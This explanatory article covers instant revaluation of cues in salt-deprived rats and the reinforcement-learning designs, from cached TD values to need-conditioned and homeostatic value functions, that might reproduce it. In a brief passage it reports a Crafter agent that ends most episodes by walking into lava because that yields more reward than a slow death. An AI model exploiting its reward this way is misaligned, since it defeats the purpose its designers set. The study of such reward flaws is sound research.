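# Instant revaluation and need-conditioned value functions in AI agents

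## What happened when rats suddenly needed salt?

Instant revaluation is a change in the value of a learned cue that happens as soon as an animal's needs change, before the animal has any new experience of what the cue predicts. A need is an internal condition, such as thirst or a lack of salt, that alters how much an outcome is worth to the animal. Psychologists have studied such changes in rats since at least the 1960s, often with salt. Many artificial agents learn what to pursue from past rewards, which are a poor guide once the agent needs something different. One remedy is a need-conditioned value function, a learned estimate of future reward that depends on the agent's current needs. Whether brains contain anything similar is disputed, and much of the dispute concerns one small experiment, which Robinson and Berridge (2013) describe in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into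 Motivational "Wanting"*.

### Three levers and an injection

The two psychologists, then at the University of Michigan, trained twelve female rats in a chamber with metal levers that could slide out of the walls. One lever came out together with a sound, such as a tone, and was always followed by a squirt of brine into the rat's mouth. The brine was 9% sodium chloride, about the concentration in the Dead Sea and three times that in seawater. Rats will not usually drink anything so salty, so the experimenters delivered it through a tube implanted in the mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a squirt of 17% sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing and served as a control.

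In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, AI safety researcher Byrnes reports that the salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, then retracted just as the brine arrived. The rat's behavior had no effect on the lever or the brine. Psychologists call this Pavlovian training, in contrast to instrumental training, where the animal's own action brings about the outcome.

After at least 50 pairings, the rats' behaviour had settled. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. They turned away from the salt lever and retreated, sometimes staying flat against the far wall while the lever was out.

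Then, one night, the experimenters gave the rats a need they had never had. They injected furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed water and salt, and deoxycorticosterone, a hormone. Together the injections mimic the signals that reach the brain when the body runs short of sodium, and by the next day they produce a strong appetite for salt. Sodium deficiency suits this experiment because laboratory animals almost never experience it, as Zhang, Berridge and colleagues noted in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Hunger would have been a worse choice because every rat has started meals hungry and ended them nearly full, so it has had many chances to learn what food is worth in either condition.

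In the test, the levers came out again but the tube stayed dry. This is called an extinction test. Because the cue appeared without the outcome, the rats had no chance to find out that brine would now taste good.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared. Within a few seconds they had grasped, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it down over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. After that first appearance, all of them stayed within 8 cm of it. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever had come out. Towards the end of the lever's appearances, over 80% of the rats also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something pleasant, though they had nothing in their mouths.

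The rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still almost never approached the control lever. The control lever is the more useful comparison, because it should also have attracted more approaches if the injections had merely made the rats restless or fond of gnawing metal. The sugar lever is weaker evidence, since the rats were already so keen on it that there may have been little room for an increase. Robinson and Berridge note that training with the sugar lever may have taught the rats to approach metal levers in general, making it easier for them to treat the salt lever that way later. This might help explain why the new appetite took the form of nibbling a lever, but not why the rats chose the salt lever and ignored the control.

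When a lever signals that a sugar pellet is about to drop into a dish, some rats go to the lever and others go to the dish. Robinson and Berridge also screened three quarters of their rats for this tendency beforehand, and both kinds were equally drawn to the salt lever.

Later the same day the experimenters turned the brine back on. Pleased reactions to the taste were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and reactions of disgust fell by more than half. So the rats now found the brine pleasant. More tellingly, the lever became no more attractive after they tasted the brine in their new condition, which means it had already gained all its appeal before that taste.

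Robinson and Berridge also checked the salt appetite independently by leaving a bottle of 3% salt solution in the rats' home cages overnight, along with food and plain water. The rats drank 20.67 ml of the solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal condition. Robinson and Berridge call this a 775% increase, but it is 7.7 times the normal amount, an increase of about 670%. Over the next two to five days, the rats' intake returned to normal as their bodies recovered the lost sodium.

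The rats had a last extinction test five days after the test in salt need. The salt lever had lost much of its attraction, and the rats partly went back to avoiding it. They had not tasted the 9% brine since the day they liked it, so the lever's value should have stayed high if it simply followed their latest experience of the brine. The return to avoidance may have been only partial because the pleasant tastings had left some trace, but the experiment was not designed to show that.

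In a separate group of 21 rats, the experimenters measured Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after they have been active, under four conditions. Fos rose most when a sodium-depleted rat encountered the salt lever, by 1,700% over normal rats in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain that helps turn cues into motivation. Salt need without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer places. The percentages are rough because the 21 animals were spread over four conditions, and the increase in one of the frontal areas that Robinson and Berridge list was not statistically significant. Still, the general pattern fits the behaviour, since the strongest response required both the lever and the need.

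### Why past reward does not explain it

Every squirt of strong brine these rats had ever received had been disgusting, and the lever had come before at least 50 of those squirts. An animal that judged things by past results would have had good reason to stay against the far wall. The rats' past could have taught them otherwise only if they had sometimes been slightly short of salt while growing up and had learned something from mildly salty food at those times. Byrnes considers this possibility worth checking but does not favour it.

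A fixed reflex does not explain the behaviour either. Evolution may well have equipped rats to like salt when they lack it, but these rats learned in training which lever went with the salty taste, and the experimenters could as easily have paired that taste with the other lever. The behaviour on the test day therefore depended on both this learned link and a new liking for the taste, which the rats had never had occasion to learn.

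The rats also weren't carrying out a plan to get salt. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that the lever was not salty, that pressing it had never produced salt, and that the rats gained nothing by gnawing it. The lever had become more attractive, and the rats responded to it roughly as they do to other attractive things. Robinson and Berridge call this pull "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from considered desire. The distinction matters for any lessons about planning drawn from the experiment, because in some other set-ups, where rats must press a lever to earn an outcome, they don't adjust until they have tasted the outcome in their new condition.

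The Michigan result came from only twelve rats, but other experiments support it. Earlier experimenters had found that sodium-depleted rats drink more of an almond or banana solution if they had previously tasted that flavour with salt. In a 2017 study, which Neuronline summarises in *Adaptive Behavior Without New Learning*, Chang, Smedley and colleagues taught rats that one chamber held salt and another held sugar. They then depleted the rats of sodium and let them explore both chambers with the salt and sugar removed. The rats spent more time than before in the salt chamber, although they had never tasted salt while depleted. A chamber is about as arbitrary a cue as the Michigan lever, and the rats received no squirts of brine, so the effect does not seem to depend on the details of the Michigan procedure.

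Other studies examined how the value of the salt taste itself changes. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), rats with normal sodium levels licked less when the liquid was salty, while sodium-depleted rats licked it vigorously. Dopamine neurons, which release a chemical messenger closely tied to reward, fell below their resting activity in the first case and responded even more strongly than they had to sugar in the second. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite change in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation of sodium appetite*. They infused salt solution into the mouths of depleted rats until some of the animals had had enough. The eager response ended abruptly, but only after the rats had received about as much sodium as they normally lose through depletion. The rats in both studies were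 tasting the salt, so they did not have to predict its value. These results show that the same liquid can be a punishment or a reward depending on the state of the body. The 2013 experiment shows that the value of a cue can change along with that of the liquid, before the rats taste the liquid again.

### Stored worth and worth worked out afresh

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe animals, and we can use its terms to say exactly what is odd about the rats.

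A *state* is an agent's situation, as far as the agent can tell. For the rat it might be "salt lever out, tone playing", and for a chess program it is the position on the board. The word can be confusing because people also speak of a hungry or thirsty state. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) separate environmental state from physiological state, and Dayan and Berridge prefer to call the environmental state "circumstance". It is simplest to use *state* for the outer situation and *need* for the inner condition, though a designer may feed both into the same learning system.

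*Reward* is a number that marks how good or bad an event is for the agent at the moment it happens. Sugar water gives a positive number, and brine gives a negative one if the rat has enough sodium. An animal's nervous system produces its reward. For an artificial agent, programmers usually write a rule that computes the reward or train a separate system to supply it.

A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much future reward follows from a state or an action. The difference from reward is easy to see in the salt lever, which did the rats no harm at all. A piece of metal slid out of a wall and slid back in. The lever had a low value only because of what came after it. The *policy* is the learned rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and in many designs it comes down to doing whatever has the highest estimated value. (The rats' movements towards and away from the levers were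 partly inborn responses to good and bad expectations, so policy fits them a little loosely.)

Agents usually learn a value function from *prediction errors*. The agent compares what happened with what it expected and moves its estimate part of the way towards what happened. On the first day, the rat has no expectations about the salt lever, so the brine is an unpleasant surprise and the lever's value drops. The next squirt is slightly less surprising. After 50 squirts the rat fully expects the brine, so there is no error left and the value settles at a low level. The best-known version of this procedure is temporal-difference learning, which updates its estimates at every step without waiting for the final outcome. It has been very influential in neuroscience because much of the activity of dopamine neurons looks like a prediction error.

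The agent is left with a *cached value*, a single number built up from past rewards with no record of which outcome produced it. Dayan and Berridge describe such values as "free-floating". A lever that came before brine and a lever that came before a mild electric shock could end up with the same number, and an agent that kept only the number could not tell them apart.

The injections leave that agent's value for the salt lever exactly as it was the night before. Millidge and colleagues explain that, under temporal-difference learning, the salt-deprived animal would keep avoiding the lever until it received brine and found it pleasant, and would then change its behaviour slowly over repeated tastings. Even that slow change is impossible in an extinction test, because no brine arrives. The most the agent could learn from such a test is that the expected unpleasantness has stopped, which could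 raise the value towards zero but not above it. This learning could not begin until the lever's first appearance was over, and by then the real rats were already chewing on the lever.

Apart from the delay, the agent has a second problem. Even if it were told that it was short of salt, it could not know which lever's value to raise. It stores one number for each of the three levers, and nothing in those numbers identifies the salt lever. The rats raised the value of the salt lever and left the others unchanged.

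The alternative is a *recomputed value*, which the agent calculates at the moment of use from the outcome it predicts and its current needs. To do this, the agent has to represent what the outcome is separately from how much it is worth. It can learn that the lever leads to a salty taste, then work out the value of that taste each time. Dayan and Berridge interpret the rats' behaviour as evidence that the rats had stored the identity of the taste, and that their current bodily state then affected its value.

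Planning ahead does not fully explain this behaviour, because many agents that predict outcomes still take the value of those outcomes from memory. A rat of that kind would see the lever, correctly predict an intensely salty taste, remember that the taste had always been horrible, and back away, just as a rat with a cached value would. Dayan and Berridge describe planning as a tree of imagined futures whose end points carry remembered values. None of the rats' trees had an end point for pleasant saltiness, so one would have had to be added immediately. Something in the rats gave a positive value to a taste they had only ever hated, in a bodily state they had never been in, while the taste was still only a prediction.

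The same problem can arise in engineering. Suppose a delivery robot learned its rounds with a battery that was always full. Going near the charging dock wasted time and earned no reward, so it learned to keep away. Then a longer route runs its battery low for the first time. If the robot has only cached values, it will still avoid the dock and will stop in the street. A rat in the equivalent position heads for what it needs at once. To do the same, the robot would need something besides a record of its past rewards. Byrnes studies motivation in animals in the hope of learning how people might control what future brain-like AI systems want. The salt experiment is relevant because what an animal wanted changed suddenly while everything it had learned stayed the same.

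## Why does a stored value lag behind a changed need?

An agent that has only cached values fails the salt test because of the rule by which it learns them. In temporal-difference learning, the rule is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, V(s) is the stored value of s, and r is the reward received on the way. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus what the agent now expects from s′, minus what it had expected from s. The learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of that error the agent corrects each time, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old value. Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, give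 the same error, without γ, as the classical account of dopamine responses.

The formula has no symbol for the agent's needs, so a change of need can alter the stored value only by changing r. The agent receives r only when the outcome arrives.

### Four squirts of brine

Suppose training has left the salt lever with a cached value of −1. Then the need changes, and brine is now worth +2. No further reward follows the brine, so V(s′) is zero and the update rule becomes V ← V + α(2 − V). With a learning rate of 0.1, each pairing of lever and brine closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the stored value and 2. The gap starts at 3, so after n pairings the value is 2 − 3 × 0.9ⁿ.

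In an extinction test no brine arrives, so r is 0. The same learner starts at −1 and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 0 each time the lever appears, so its value after n appearances is −0.9ⁿ.

| Lever appearances since the need changed | Value if brine follows | Value if nothing follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| 2 | −0.43 | −0.81 |
| 3 | −0.19 | −0.73 |
| 4 | +0.03 | −0.66 |
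| 10 | +0.95 | −0.35 |
| 50 | +1.98 | −0.01 |

With brine, the value first turns positive at the fourth pairing. A higher learning rate reduces the number of pairings needed, from 41 at a rate of 0.01 to one at 0.5. Designers tend to keep the rate low because rewards vary and a low rate averages out the variation. Even at a rate of 1, where the value depends only on the latest experience, the agent has to receive the brine once in its new condition.

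The value also lags when the need goes away. Once the value has climbed to +2 and the body has recovered its sodium, the agent needs eleven disgusting squirts before the value drops below zero again. The rats' appetite for salt faded within two to five days, so an agent whose needs changed that quickly could easily still be learning about one condition when the next began.

The rats' extinction test delivers no brine, so its ten presentations of the salt lever would bring this learner's value for the lever only to −0.35. Even a learning rate of 1 would bring it only to 0, which would leave the salt lever no more attractive than the control lever. Faster learning alone therefore can't explain the rats' behaviour.

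### Habits that outlive their reward

The lag is worse when many steps separate an action from its reward than when one lever press is followed directly by one squirt. Most of what a person or a capable machine does is many steps away from any reward.

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), Byrnes imagines an alien deleting from someone's brain the reward for being admired by people they look up to. The person tells a joke, their friends laugh, and they feel nothing. After a few such evenings they stop joking, and later they may stop seeing those friends. They take longer to give up football, which they have always watched. Over the years they have come to think of themselves as a football fan because it helped them fit in, perhaps without noticing the reason. Fitting in has to lose its appeal first, and then being a fan, before they stop watching.

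Stored values fall in order, starting with the step just before the reward, because only that step's value is updated directly from r in the formula. Each earlier step's value is updated toward V(s′), the stored value of the next step, so it can't fall until that value has fallen. Byrnes describes the simplest case, in which the correction moves back exactly one step on each run. This happens when the learning rate is 1. At lower rates, the correction is slower and more spread out.

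In a chain of five steps that used to end in a reward of 1, with no discounting, each step has a value of 1. Suppose the reward drops to 0 and the agent updates each step's value as it passes, at a learning rate of 0.1. After 20 runs, the last step's value is down to 0.12, while the first step's is still 0.96. The last step loses half its value by the seventh run, and the first step by the 47th.

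An agent can update its stored values faster by keeping a fading record of the states it has recently visited and correcting all their values when a surprise comes. It can also describe its situation in terms that stay the same along the way, such as "going out to lunch", so that one correction covers the whole trip. With either method, the agent still has to experience the changed outcome and be surprised by it before it corrects anything.

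Byrnes expects that training a powerful AI system from scratch would take a year or more. If developers discovered that part of its reward signal was wrong, they would therefore want to correct the reward and let the learned values catch up. In the meantime, the system would act on motives they already knew were faulty. He compares this to a car whose wheels respond late to the steering wheel. His remedy, covered in a later section, is to store a separate value for each kind of reward.

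An agent avoids this lag if it plans all the way to the reward and works out that reward by the new rule. It would see that admiration now earns nothing and change course at once. Psychologists use the speed of such changes to judge whether a mouse is planning. A commenter on the essay argued that the problem belongs only to model-free learning, which caches values without a model of the world. But many planning systems look only some way ahead and use a cached value for whatever lies beyond. Such an agent would stop joking straight away, because the laughter is seconds off, but could keep watching football for months.

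Animals show something like this split. Dayan and Berridge review experiments in which one cue came directly before an outcome and a second cue gained its meaning only through the first. When the experimenters changed the worth of the outcome, responses to the first cue changed immediately, while responses to the second changed much less. Other cues and actions may also resist revaluation more the further they are from an outcome. Pure caching doesn't predict the immediate change, because the first cue's cached value would have stayed the same. The pattern fits animals that recompute values close to the outcome and rely more on stored values further away.

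### Turning the stored value up or down

The smallest repair would leave the cached values alone and adjust them at the moment of use. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues proposed this in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, incentive salience being the pull that a cue exerts on an animal. In their model, the pull of a cue is:

Ṽ(s) = r̃(r, κ) + γ V(s′)

The reward r tied to the cue and the value V(s′) of what comes next are both learned in the ordinary way. The model adds κ (kappa), a positive number that reflects the state of the body. When the body is in the same condition as during training, κ equals 1 and the model gives the ordinary temporal-difference value. A stronger appetite raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1. The function r̃ gives the adjusted reward, and its simplest form is r̃ = κ × r.

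Multiplying the learned reward by κ works well for hunger. A lever that signals food and has a learned reward of +1 rises to +3 when κ is 3 and falls to +0.2 when κ is 0.2. Because κ never overwrites the learned reward, the old value returns without relearning as soon as the appetite passes.

Multiplying the learned reward by κ makes the problem worse for the salt lever. The learned reward is −1, so a κ of 3 gives −3, and a rat that badly needed salt would avoid the lever more strongly than before. A κ close to zero brings the value close to zero, but no positive κ makes it positive.

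A negative multiplier can turn a negative reward positive, but Zhang and colleagues reject it because it reverses the order of similar outcomes. For example, if mild, medium and strong salt solutions have rewards of −0.2, −0.5 and −1, multiplying by −2 gives +0.4, +1 and +2, so the strongest solution goes from worst to best. They argue that in real reversals, the outcome that was best often stays best, even as the whole group moves from pleasant to unpleasant or back.

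The additive rule r̃ = r + log κ covers cases where the sign changes. The logarithm is zero when κ is 1, positive above that and negative below, so a change in the body shifts all the values up or down together and preserves their order. With the natural logarithm, the salt lever's value of −1 becomes positive once κ exceeds about 2.7 and reaches +2 when κ is about 20.

Some of the support for the model comes from an experiment earlier than the one with the levers. The Michigan group trained rats to expect strong brine after one tone and sugar after another, and recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that relays the brain's motivational signals on their way to behaviour. Before the injections, only the sugar tone triggered high firing. After the injections, but before the rats had tasted salt again, the brine tone triggered at least as much firing as the sugar tone, while the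 response to a meaningless control tone did not rise. This is strong evidence that the change happens at the moment of use. But as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the result can't show whether the change is a multiplication or an addition, because a neuron's firing rate can't go below zero.

### What the gain has to be told

The additive form needs outside information to get the sign right. Each κ in the model belongs to one appetite and its rewards and cues, so a need for salt has to raise the κ for the salt lever without changing the κ for the sugar lever. The cached values don't identify the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge, who apply the additive formula to their own rats, accept that the animals must also have drawn on a memory of the salty taste.

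The modeller also has to know beforehand whether the sign will change, in order to choose between addition and multiplication, and has to pick a κ large enough to change it. *Modeling incentive salience in Pavlovian learning more parsimoniously* (2022) treats this switching between formulas as arbitrary. Its alternative always multiplies but lets several bodily signals contribute to the value of one outcome, and it fits two datasets as well as the older model does. In an invented example, brine has an attractive part worth +0.5, because it contains sodium, and a repellent part worth −1.5, because it is so strong, for a total of −1. If salt need multiplies only the attractive part, by 7, the total becomes 3.5 − 1.5 = +2. The sign changes although every multiplier is positive. An agent can do this only if it has stored the two parts separately, because it can't recover +0.5 and −1.5 from −1.

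Van Swieten and Bogacz point to another gap. Because κ measures how far the body's condition has shifted since training, an agent would need to know which condition it was in when it learned about each cue. They also compare the additive formula with dopamine recordings by Cone and colleagues. In rats trained with normal sodium levels and tested when they needed salt, the salt cue triggered almost no dopamine response, whereas the formula predicts a clear rise. This result is in tension with the ventral pallidum recordings and is a reason to be cautious about the exact formula.

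Their own model measures need directly as m, the desired level of a resource minus the current level, so m is positive in a shortage and negative in a surplus. An outcome is then worth roughly m × r, where r now means the amount of the resource gained. *Neural Networks With Motivation* uses the same idea in its simplest form, multiplying the amount of salt by −1 in a normal rat and by +1 in a deprived one. The negative multiplier causes no problem here because it acts on an amount of salt, and the agent never stores the disgust.

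Van Swieten and Bogacz treat the product m × r as an approximation. In their full expression, m × r − r²/2, a large dose can overshoot what the body needs. With m at 2, a dose of 2 is worth +2 and a dose of 4 is worth 0. With the product alone, the strongest brine would always be best for a deprived rat, and the worry about order would return.

In their account, learning is slow when m is near zero. This fits the dopamine data, but the Michigan rats learned a good deal about the salt lever while their sodium was normal. The model can allow for that if ordinary rats count as having a strong need to avoid more salt. Either way, the agent needs a rule for turning a predicted amount of salt into a value, and the rule must cover bodily conditions the agent has never experienced.

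## Is it enough to give an agent its needs as an input?

An agent can learn such a rule from experience if its designers let it observe its own needs. The delivery robot that avoided its charging dock couldn't tell a full battery from an empty one. Its designers could add the battery gauge to its observations, alongside the cameras. The robot could then learn one value for the dock at 90% charge and another at 5%. It would still learn from prediction errors and store the results, but it would store a value for each combination of place and charge.

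### A value for every state and need

An ordinary value function, V(s), takes a state and returns one number. A goal-conditioned value function, V(s, g), also takes a target g and estimates progress towards it, so a corridor can have a high value when the target is the kitchen and a low value when it is the cellar. A need-conditioned value function, V(s, h), can work the same way, where the extra input h is the level of something in the agent's body, such as salt or charge.

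A goal is a target, and once the agent reaches it, it has finished, whereas a low salt level makes salty things more valuable wherever they are. A need also changes as the agent acts, while a goal usually stays the same. Walking drains a robot's battery, and a few swallows of brine can turn a shortage of salt into a surplus. An agent with V(s, h) therefore has to learn how its behaviour will change its needs, h, as well as the state, s.

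Some designs take need weights as input instead of bodily levels. In *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cognitive Modeling* (2024), the value of an action is Q(s, a, w), the most reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s while its need weights are w. For example, w could be salt +2 and sugar +1, or salt −1 and sugar +1.

The idea of using one value function for many purposes became well known through work on goals. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) at Google DeepMind trained single networks to estimate V(s, g), the value of state s for goal g. An earlier system, Horde, kept a separate value function for each goal, so it had no estimates for goals outside its list. A single network can generalize to new goals because goals resemble one another. A network that has learned how to reach one square of a maze has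 learned most of what it needs to reach the square next to it.

Schaul and colleagues put known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They found a short list of numbers for each row and each column, so that multiplying a row's list by a column's list item by item and adding up the products gave roughly the table entry. They then trained one network to produce the list for any state and another to produce the list for any goal. Lists of seven numbers were enough for good behaviour in a small grid world with deadly lava squares.

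In that world, networks trained on a random half of the possible goals produced useful values for the other half. Another test used a maze of four rooms, with training goals in three rooms and test goals in the fourth. On a scale where random movement scores 0% and the best possible behaviour scores 100%, the agent scored about 24%, so most of its skill did not transfer to the fourth room. This was despite the network having been trained on that room's squares as positions, though never as goals.

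### Reward as a fall in drive

V(s, h) can only be learned if the reward depends on h. The best-known rule for this comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, salt and other internal conditions within safe limits. Each condition has a set point, its ideal level. *Drive* is the distance of the body from its set points, and reward is the fall in drive that an event brings about. For a single need:

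D(h) = |h* − h|

r = D(h) − D(h + K)

Here h is the current level, h* is the set point, and K is the amount the agent receives. With a set point of 10, three units of salt have the following worth:

| Salt level before | Distance before | Distance after | Worth of three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

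The salt is the same in every row. It changes from a reward to a punishment because the agent already has nearly enough, and nobody has to decide in advance whether the reward's sign should flip.

The full formula covers several needs at once:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

To get its drive, the agent raises each need's distance from its set point to the power n, adds up the results and takes the m-th root. Keramati and Gutkin favour exponents with n greater than m and m greater than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single need's drive is the square of its distance. Three units of salt are then worth 36 − 9 = 27 at level 4, and 81 − 36 = 45 at level 1. The same dose is worth more when the shortage is deeper, as food is to hungrier animals. The formula that van Swieten and Bogacz use, m × r − r²/2 in their notation, is the same rule with drive set to half the squared distance.

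These exponents also make needs compete. Suppose the agent at salt level 4 is also six units short of water. The salt reduces its drive from √(6⁴ + 6⁴), about 50.9, to √(3⁴ + 6⁴), about 37.1, so it is worth 13.8, compared with 27 for an agent that is not thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reducing the appetite for phosphorus.

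They also proved that an agent that maximizes this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided that it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the total reward along any path equals the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so going close to starvation and back would earn the same total reward as resting. With discounting, the agent can't gain by starving itself to enjoy a meal later, because the loss comes first and counts for more.

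### What agents with need inputs have done

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) applied the rule to a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. The robot lived in a walled arena with red and blue food balls, each supplying one of two imaginary nutrients. Its network received 27 numbers about its posture and movement, 40 about the nearest food in each direction, and two about its own nutrient levels. The reward was the fall in drive, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture. In the basic version of the body, a robot that started at its set point and ate nothing would die after about five and a half simulated minutes.

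Apart from the posture penalty, the robots' only incentive to learn to move was keeping the two levels steady. They also developed long-run eating patterns like those biologists have measured in animals. When the only food available has the wrong balance of nutrients, an animal must eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or something in between, and species differ in how they compromise. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced several of these compromises by changing how the simulated body processed food, and shifted the pattern by changing each nutrient's weight in the reward.

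Other versions have a more lifelike body. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), the agent's levels drift even when it does nothing, and it can get tired muscles or lack sleep. It learned to keep two resources near their set points in a flat arena. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews agents that learn the same kind of regulation from images, and one that runs on a physical robot. In one condition of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the agent's network takes in its partner's internal state as well as its own.

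These agents survive, but their survival doesn't show how much their learned values depend on need. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested this directly in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained an agent for ten billion steps in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earned 1 point the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and gained or lost 0.1 whenever its health rose or fell. Health gradually falls when food, water or energy runs out, but the reward had no term for thirst itself.

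Naderi and colleagues then took saved moments from the game, added or removed nearby water, and recorded how much the agent's value estimate changed. They repeated this with the agent's health and water levels set high or low. If the network had learned what water is for, nearby water should have added the most value when both levels were low. It did in 82.25% of test states, and the matching test for food succeeded in 83.24%. So one network with ordinary training can learn that a resource is worth more to an agent that needs it, although it got the comparison wrong in about one state in six.

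The same agent ended 69% of 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. Almost every time, its food, water or energy was down to two or less on a scale of nine. By then it had usually collected most of the achievements, so little reward remained, and a slow death would have reduced its reward while lava did not. Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, which stopped the behaviour and also improved performance on the two hardest achievements. An agent can receive its thirst as an input, but the reward determines whether it learns to respond by drinking or by ending the game. A reward for falls in drive has the same problem. Once the agent is at the set point, later changes can only leave it with less reward, so ending the episode without a penalty would be its best option.

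### One network or one for each need

Another question is whether one network should handle all the needs. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two agents in a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. The agents saw a three-by-three patch of the grid and their four internal levels. Every level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell slightly with each step. One agent had a single network that learned from the combined drive. The other had four smaller networks, each of which learned from the drive of one need. That agent added up the four networks' scores for each possible move and took the move with the highest total. Each agent had 1.09 million adjustable parameters and learned over 30,000 steps.

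The single network did well only after a long period of random exploration, which the experimenters had to tune, while the four modules did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules produce exploration as a side effect of favoring different actions. When the thirst module determines the action, the agent goes to places where the other modules would not have taken it.

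Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed the fourth level at 20, far above anything either agent had encountered. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent was almost unaffected.

The reward is a more likely cause of the single network's failure than an inability to handle an unfamiliar need, since every module also received the unusual reading of 20 as an input and still worked. Dulberg and colleagues used the exponents 4 and 2, so the stuck level alone contributed a drive of 15², or 225. If the single network then brought another level from one unit away to its set point, the combined drive fell from √(15⁴ + 1) to √15⁴, a reward of about 0.002. The module responsible for that level would still have received a reward of 1 for the same change. The competition between needs that makes the formula lifelike therefore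 left the single network with almost no reward for correcting the other levels. Rewarding a single network for reducing the plain sum of the four separate drives would show how much of the failure came from the network and how much from the reward.

The later paper *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023) found that modular agents also kept their advantage in changing environments and coped better as the number of needs grew. It attributes this to their built-in exploration and more efficient internal representations. Modules are a step towards the designs that store values separately and weight them, but the agent in the 2022 experiment still had to learn what each need level meant, because the levels remained inputs.

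### A changing reward or a changing world?

Byrnes argues that an agent with changing needs can still have the fixed reward function that ordinary reinforcement learning assumes. He makes this point in a comment on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay in which Millidge asks how brains redirect learned behaviour without retraining. If the reward depends on adjustable parameters, a designer can treat them as facts about the environment that happen to matter for reward, so they become changing inputs to a fixed function. Whether we call this a changing reward function or a fixed one with changing inputs is only a matter of wording.

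His example has three slot machines whose odds change completely, occasionally and without warning. After each change, a gambler plays badly until they have learned the new odds. Suppose instead that the odds never change, but the machines pay out food, friendship and rest in different proportions, and the gambler's body switches between hunger, loneliness and tiredness. If the gambler can't feel which need they have, they play badly after every switch for the same reason. A light showing the current odds would solve the first problem, and the ability to feel hunger, loneliness and tiredness would solve the second.

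The argument holds and answers the objection in principle, because adding needs to the state turns the problem into one that standard methods can handle. The larger problem may not be much harder. Another commenter on the essay points out that an agent has far fewer needs than its environment has features. Four needs with ten levels each give 10,000 combinations, but Schaul and colleagues found that their networks generalised well after training on about a quarter of the possible pairs of state and goal.

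But the light helps only a gambler who has learned what each colour means. One who has played only under green and blue is no better off when the light turns purple than a gambler with no light. Millidge accepts in the discussion that a designer could add the body's condition to the state, but he cites the Michigan rats, for which sodium depletion was a similarly unfamiliar signal.

The colours of the light are arbitrary, so the gambler has to learn what each one means by playing. In contrast, a formula determines how much salt is worth at each salt level, and in an artificial agent the designer wrote that formula. An agent that receives only a gauge reading and a reward has to learn the formula from examples, although the designer could have supplied it.

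### Levels the agent has never reached

A network can fill gaps between its training examples more reliably than it can extend beyond them. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) write in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that giving a network a description of the task relies on its power of interpolation. In the lava world, the agent trained on a random half of the goals, which surrounded the untrained half. The fourth room of the maze lay outside the training goals, and a severe shortage is similarly outside the training experience of an agent that has always been comfortable.

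Suppose an agent with a salt set point of 10 has only ever been between levels 9 and 11, and three units of salt were worth −1 at level 9 and −3 at levels 10 and 11. At level 4, the correct value is +3. The agent's network would predict +9 if it extended the trend between 9 and 10 in a straight line, or −1 if it repeated the nearest value it had seen. Both predictions fit everything the agent has experienced, but the second would lead it to avoid the salt it needs.

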